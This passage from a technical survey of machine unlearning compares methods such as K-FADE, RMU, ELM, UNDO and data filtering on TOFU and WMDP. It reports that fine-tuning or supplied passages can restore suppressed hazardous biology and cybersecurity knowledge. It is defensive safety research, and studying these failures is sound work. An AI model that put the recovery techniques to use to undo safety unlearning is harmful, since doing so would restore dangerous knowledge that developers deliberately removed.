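where g is a weighted gradient that raises the loss on the forget set. The bracketed part, which they evaluate at the retrained model, favours weights that matter for forgetting over those that matter for retention. The H_r⁻¹ in front comes from the limit on retained outputs.

Huang and colleagues avoid calculating H_r⁻¹. Their method takes an ordinary forgetting step, follows it with several training steps on retained data, and then moves the original weights toward the resulting weights. Suppose the curvatures of two weights on retained data are 1 and 0.01, and the forgetting step moves both by 1. After ten retention steps with a learning rate of 0.5, about 0.001 of the first movement and 0.95 of the second remain. The retention steps have undone almost exactly the movement that harmed performance on retained data. The method removed a whole class from an image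 generator trained on CIFAR-10 in 50 steps, while earlier methods took thousands.

### K-FADE step by step

K-FADE, by McKinney and colleagues, calculates the preconditioned step directly, using the derivation given earlier for limits on output change. It works as follows:

1. Divide the forget set into K parts, one for each step.
2. Fit K-FAC or EK-FAC to the retain set at the current weights, which gives an approximate Gauss-Newton matrix G.
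3. Calculate the gradient g of the forgetting loss on the next part of the forget set.
4. Precondition it with damping μ, which gives r = (G + μI)⁻¹g.
5. Change the weights by α · r / √(gᵀr), then return to the second step.

The square root fixes the size of the output change. Without damping, the quadratic formula predicts a KL divergence of α²/2 on the retain set, regardless of the length of g. If g were ten times as long, r would be too, so the weight change would stay the same.

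K-FADE still increases the forgetting loss, as gradient ascent does, but it avoids diverging by taking only one to eight steps of a fixed size. It also has no λ to tune, although the developer has to choose α, K and μ. After fitting G and collecting the gradient, the developer can try many values of α and μ for a single step with little extra computation.

McKinney and colleagues use ordinary cross-entropy as the forgetting loss for TOFU, and the negative log-odds of each token, −ln(p/(1 − p)), for suppressing a subject. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to a token's logit has size 1 − p, which is only 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99. With log-odds, the slope always has size 1, so high-probability tokens contribute as much as other tokens from the start.

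Fitting G to both the forget set and the retain set generally damaged other outputs more than fitting it to the retain set alone. Using only the retain set can also be right for matching a retrained model. In the earlier example of a mean, using the curvature of only the three retained numbers gives 4 − 6/3 = 2, which is exactly the retrained value, while the influence estimate is 2.5. Khan and Swaroop's penalty also covers the removed example, but they then subtract that example's loss along with its curvature.

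K-FADE changes only the two large matrices in each feed-forward layer, which hold 52% of the weights in Mistral-7B.

### K-FADE on TOFU

McKinney and colleagues ran K-FADE for one step on Llama-2-7B, using K-FAC. For each method, the table shows the version with the highest product of forget quality and utility when forgetting 10% of the authors.

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE, retained authors | ROUGE, forgotten authors |
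|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| KL minimisation | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| SOUL | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Of the methods here, only K-FADE produced truth ratios that the test couldn't distinguish from the retrained model's. But its answers about retained authors reproduced only about half of the reference wording, compared with 98% for the retrained model. The utility score shows little of this loss because it also includes real authors and general facts, where K-FADE scored 0.90 and 0.86. As in model editing, the damage was worst for the facts most similar to the target.

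The retrained model has a ROUGE score of 0.41 on forgotten authors because its wrong answers share phrasing with the right ones. SOUL's score of 0.02 is therefore much too low to match the retrained model well. In the examples McKinney and colleagues give, SOUL answered English questions in Cyrillic characters.

K-FADE's answers were less fluent than SimNPO's. When asked which genre an author in the forget set writes in, the retrained model answered horror, while K-FADE's model repeated the author's first name over and over. The truth ratio can't detect such failures because it only compares the probabilities the model assigns to answers supplied by the test.

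K-FADE's lead over SimNPO in forget quality was much smaller when the task was to forget 5% of authors (0.87 against 0.63). K-FADE's ROUGE score on retained authors was 0.61, against 0.44 for SimNPO.

In the earlier comparison of curvature matrices on Phi-1.5, the diagonal matrix could also reach a high forget quality, but only by changing retained outputs much more and lowering utility. This suggests that much of K-FADE's advantage comes from the interactions between weights that K-FAC keeps. K-FADE with K-FAC took slightly less time than SimNPO's ten passes over the forget set, and K-FADE with EK-FAC fitted to 900 examples took about as long as SimNPO.

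### Suppressing hazardous knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests output suppression. It provides multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and documents to use as forget sets. There is no retrained model to match, and the aim is to lower accuracy to about 25%, the level of guessing, without damaging the model in other ways.

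McKinney and colleagues applied K-FADE to Zephyr-7B, taking four steps for biology and four for cybersecurity. They changed only layers 3 to 6. For each biology step, they used a retain set of 4,000 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens each, or about two million tokens in total. For the cybersecurity steps, they added 4,000 harmless passages about cybersecurity. They ran everything on a single processor.

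The measure of side effects was the average KL divergence per token on the original model's answers to 30,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. None of the Alpaca text was used to fit G. MT-Bench is a score out of 10 that GPT-4 gives for the quality of written answers.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | KL on ordinary instructions (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
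| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

The three methods suppressed the answers equally well, and their MMLU scores differed little. They differed much more clearly in KL divergence, where K-FADE's 95% confidence interval was 0.024 to 0.035, well below RMU's 0.044 to 0.061. SOUL isn't in the table because, in preliminary runs, it lowered MMLU scores much more than the other methods for the same amount of suppression.

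The averages don't show how the damage differed between methods. ELM slightly changed the model's answers to nearly all the instructions, with few extreme changes. RMU and K-FADE both produced a long tail of answers that changed completely, but K-FADE changed the rest less than RMU did.

The extreme cases show what each method suppressed by mistake. K-FADE's model produced gibberish when asked how a virus enters a cell, with a KL divergence of nearly 18 nats. Its other failures also involved genetics and cell biology, perhaps because the forget set consisted of research papers on viruses. RMU's model failed to summarise short passages about smallpox and Ebola. ELM's model answered simple programming questions with irrelevant remarks. If every answer counts equally, an average KL divergence of 0.029 nats means that at most about 50 answers in 30,000 can be as bad as K-FADE's worst, but a biology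 student would encounter such answers far more often.

Whether these answers count as damage depends on the suppression policy. A developer who wants the model to keep teaching basic biology could add such questions to the retain set, which would make K-FADE avoid the directions those questions depend on. That would probably also make the hazardous answers harder to suppress, since both kinds of answer draw on some of the same knowledge.

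### Fine-tuning undoes the suppression

McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned the suppressed models for 200 steps on batches of eight texts, with separate runs for general Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers, and a small part of the biology forget set. This restored nearly all the lost accuracy on the biology questions. For RMU and ELM, even the Wikipedia text was enough. K-FADE resisted the Wikipedia text best, but not the biology papers.

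A developer who still controls the weights can suppress the answers again without repeating the calculation. The program adds the old weight change to the fine-tuned model:

θ_new = θ_finetuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_original).

This lowered accuracy on the biology questions again, even in models fine-tuned on the forget set itself, and it worked much better with K-FADE's weight change than with RMU's or ELM's. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model on its own servers could therefore add the change back after each customer's training, but it couldn't do so for a model whose weights people can download.

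## Whether the right outputs mean the information is gone

Fine-tuning on harmless biology papers restored most of the answers that K-FADE had suppressed, so the model's weights must still have held much of the knowledge behind those answers. This is a problem whenever developers judge unlearning by outputs alone, because two networks can give the same outputs on every tested input and still differ in what their weights hold.

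The network f(x) = a·b·x is a simple example. Suppose unlearning sets a to 0 but leaves b at 1, while a network that never learned the task has a = 0 and b = 0.01. Both output 0 for every x, so the function-space distance between them is zero on any reference distribution. A developer then trains both to output 1 at x = 1, using gradient descent on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1. The first network's output passes 0.9 after 15 steps, and the second's after 66.

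A small training step changes the output at x = 1 by about the learning rate times the error times a² + b², the squared length of the Jacobian. That squared length starts at 1 for the first network and 0.0001 for the second. The outputs at the current weights don't determine the Jacobian, so no one can tell the two networks apart by querying them before the extra training starts.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves a similar result for classifiers. An unlearned model can match a retrained model's output on every training example even when the activations in their last hidden layers differ. According to *K-Bench* (2026), unlearning methods that change the weights nevertheless assume that a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows.

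How much this matters depends on who has access to the model. Anyone who can send inputs can try unusual ones, so hidden knowledge may come out even if a company keeps the weights on its own servers. Further training is mainly a concern for models that people can download or fine-tune through a hosted service. Reading information from activations usually requires the weights, so it matters for released models. It also matters to the patient whose letters a company used, if he objects to the company holding the information at all.

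### Slightly altered images

In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) made tiny random changes to forgotten images and compared how often unlearned and retrained classifiers still recognised them. They call the ratio of the two rates *residual knowledge*. If the unlearned classifier recognises 60 of 100 altered copies and the retrained one recognises 40, the ratio is 1.5. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of forgotten images showed residual knowledge under changes too small for a person to notice.

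Ordinary scores can miss this. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, Golatkar and colleagues' linearized method came within about 3 percentage points of a retrained model, averaged over four accuracy measures, but its residual knowledge stayed above 1.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement near the forgotten images is inevitable unless unlearning is exact. In a high-dimensional space, almost every point lies close to any region that fills half the space, so a small change to an image usually reaches a region where the models disagree. However, the proof assumes that the models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs, which needn't be true of two similar models. The guaranteed probability of disagreement can also be tiny. It contains the factor 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), where ε and δ measure how easily someone could distinguish the two models statistically. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001,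 this factor is about 0.00003. The experiments are therefore better evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is.

Their remedy, RURK, extends the forgetting loss to altered copies of the forgotten images while training on the retained ones. This kept the ratio near 1 for the smallest changes but pushed it below 1 for larger ones, meaning the classifier was worse than a retrained one at recognising those images. RURK's network was also slower than a retrained one to relearn the forgotten images. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network learned them in about 17 passes, while RURK's hadn't learned them after 30. The network produced by NegGrad+, a version of gradient difference, needed only one pass, although its accuracy scores were about as close to the retrained network's as RURK's were.

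Covering every possible alteration isn't feasible. Hsu and colleagues compare it to making a classifier perfectly robust against adversarial inputs, which nobody has achieved. They leave text for later work, partly because it is unclear what should count as a small change to a sentence.

### One set of outputs, two starting points

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report the clearest test of output matching in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and an "oracle" of the same size on the English text alone. They wanted to make the first model forget Korean. In a second test, with models of 300 million weights, they wanted to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

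In each test, they trained two student networks to match the oracle's predictions on both the retained and the forgotten material, using KL divergence as the loss. One student started as the model that had the unwanted ability, and the other started with random weights. This loss fell towards zero for both.

The researchers then trained the oracle and both students on the forgotten material. The student previously trained on Korean relearned it quickly, while the randomly initialized student learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern, which held at every learning rate the researchers tried.

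When a model relearns quickly after ordinary unlearning, its outputs may never have matched a retrained model's. Here, the oracle supplied the correct target for every prediction. The students had the same architecture, loss and training data, so the difference in relearning must have come from their starting weights. A tighter KL limit would hardly have helped, because both students already matched the oracle closely. Adding the forgotten material to the reference distribution wouldn't have helped either, because the distribution already included it.

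These were small models, and Korean made up half of the first model's training data. A single diagnosis might leave much less behind in the weights. But the experiment shows that a model can match a retrained model's outputs almost perfectly, on both retained and forgotten data, and still relearn the forgotten data faster than the retrained model would.

### Starting again with new weights

In the two-weight example, moving from (0, 1) to (0, 0.01) would remove the first network's head start without changing any output. A limit on output change allows this move but does not push training towards it. Lee and colleagues do something similar. They apply an existing unlearning method and then distil the result, training a new, randomly initialised network to reproduce its predictions. The new networks relearned much more slowly than the unlearned ones, and in some cases almost as slowly as a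 model trained only on filtered data.

The result depends on how well the first step works. After RMU, the arithmetic model got only 62% of addition and subtraction problems right, compared with 80% after a method that trains the model to give uniform predictions on forgotten material. The network distilled from the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning.

Distilling into an entirely new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

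θ = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. Raising α makes the student more resistant to relearning but lengthens the training needed to repair it. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

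UNDO worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model with about 2 billion weights. It slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88 points lower on average, and other methods offered a similar tradeoff. The researchers suspect that they trained the damaged model too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. A company that already plans to distil a large model into one that is cheaper to run could apply unlearning first with little extra computation. Using 60% of the computation of retraining for a single deletion request would be hard to justify.

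### Recovering facts that the extra training doesn't contain

Doubts about whether unlearned facts are really gone predate this work. Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal strictly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* For example, if a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should be the same, apart from random variation in training, as if the true date were 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero.

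Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they used an indirect test. They made a model unlearn many unrelated facts, retrained it on some of them, and asked about the others. The retraining data doesn't contain those other answers, so a model that gives them must still have held them in its weights. With each of the three unlearning methods they tested on facts from pretraining, Llama 3 (8B) recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training.

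Facts taught by fine-tuning were harder to recover. For invented birthdays, recovery rates were below 35% for two of the three methods. Tests that teach facts by fine-tuning, as TOFU does, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts learned in pretraining.

Newer methods do far better on this kind of test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the following accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B.

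| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| RMU, after further training | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| Best new combination | 25.9% | 22.8% | 25.9% |
| Best new combination, after further training | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

The new combination also did less harm to general knowledge than RMU. It scored 63.8 to 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original model and 45.5 to 56.8% for RMU.

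Xiao and colleagues explain the improvement by looking at which directions in the activations change. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the directions in which activations vary most, and these are common to many texts. Further training on related text quickly reverses the change. In a linear approximation, the share of the change that training reverses along a direction with variance σ² is

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

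where T is the number of steps and c is a constant. If cT = 3, training reverses 95% of the change where σ² = 1, but only 3% where σ² = 0.01. The new combination therefore removes the high-variance directions before calculating the forgetting loss, and filters similar directions out of the gradients.

The filtering step comes from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025). Across 50 unlearning runs in that paper, forgetting survived later fine-tuning if it occurred while the loss on retained data was within 0.1% of its starting value, but was usually reversible if it occurred after the loss had risen further. This suggests that very strictly limiting damage to retained behaviour can help make unlearning last, although the experiment limited the loss rather than the change in outputs.

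None of this proves that the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering some would not bring back the rest. Xiao and colleagues focus on further training and leave attacks that use unusual prompts to later work.

### Reading the activations

The results of examining a network's activations are hard to interpret, even though this seems more direct than checking its outputs. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes an image classifier that, after unlearning with SCRUB, never gave the right label for the forgotten classes. A simple linear classifier trained on its activations still recognised about 75% of images from those classes. But a network that was never trained on cats may have learned shapes and textures that help separate cats from dogs. The 75% is evidence of leftover information only if the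 same procedure does worse on a network retrained without the forgotten classes.

Yong and colleagues removed one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the unlearned networks with ten retrained ones. They measured how similar each network's activations on the forgotten images were to those of the retrained networks, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also counted how many passes over a few forgotten images each network needed to relearn the class. Before relearning, all the networks in their table had almost no accuracy on the class.

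| Network | Similarity to retrained networks | Passes needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| SSD | 0.60 | 25–35 |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 4–5, but lost every other class |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | Did not relearn |

POUR-D and SSD relearned the class sooner than the retrained networks and were much better at keeping the other classes, which suggests that they still held useful information. But the Amnesiac network had the least similar activations and never relearned the class during the test, so unusual activations can indicate either damage or hidden knowledge. Failing to find information also doesn't prove that it is gone. Deeb and Roger note that linear classifiers find little in the activations of RMU models, even though certain prompts can still draw out the knowledge.

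### Models that never learned the material

The best comparison is with a model that never saw the unwanted material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data without documents related to biological threats. One version of their filter flags suspicious documents with a keyword list, then uses a small classifier to decide which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

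The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions, but it quickly undid the safeguards in the other models.

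*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a smaller difference in a test of how many steps models took to catch up with an unfiltered one. A model unlearned with RMU took 50 steps. A strictly filtered model took 350, as did a model trained to confine the unwanted knowledge to particular weights that developers could then remove.

However, removing knowledge from the weights doesn't control every output. The filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. One added safeguard, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, blocked these answers. Combining it with filtering gave broader protection than either alone, but no model resisted further training combined with supplied passages.

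Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help a patient who complains about a finished model unless the company retrains it. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading AI companies do some basic filtering, but removing whole documents can discard a lot of harmless text.

Slow relearning doesn't prove that the information is gone either. *DETER* (2026) describes models whose developers actively suppressed a subject during pretraining. These models needed more than twice as much fine-tuning to learn the subject as models trained on filtered data. A model can't know less about a subject than one that never encountered it, so at least part of this resistance must come from something that makes learning harder. A fairer test of unlearning is whether a model relearns at the same speed as a retrained one. *SHRED* (2026) makes this comparison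 on TOFU by training the unlearned models and a retrained model on the same 40 forgotten examples. If an unlearned model improves more than the retrained one, that suggests it had retained some of the information.

### When matching outputs is enough

Users of a hosted model see only its outputs. The bound of Golatkar and colleagues implies that if every possible output matched a retrained model's, information left in the weights would make no difference to these users. Yong and colleagues accept that output tests remain useful for models whose weights are private, and Deeb and Roger concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. A hosting company can also screen prompts and answers, and refuse requests to fine-tune the model.

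This reply holds only if the weights stay private and the tests cover what users will type. Widening the reference distribution helps with the second condition. For the patient's letters, a developer could add misspelled questions, questions in other languages, and indirect questions about the diagnosis. RURK suggests that such additions can reduce leaks on nearby inputs, though they can also make the model overshoot the retrained one. Adding prompts can't solve the problem of later training, because the networks in the two-weight example already agree on every input.

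A developer can instead penalise relearning, by simulating further training and adjusting the weights so that this training works less well. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a related penalty with NPO on Zephyr-7B. After retraining on 60 examples, the model unlearned with NPO alone answered 63% of hazardous biology questions correctly, about the same as the original model scored in McKinney and colleagues' tests. With the penalty added, it answered 36% correctly.

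Such a penalty may protect only against the kinds of training its developers anticipated. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had trained to resist harmful fine-tuning. After trying a wider range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.
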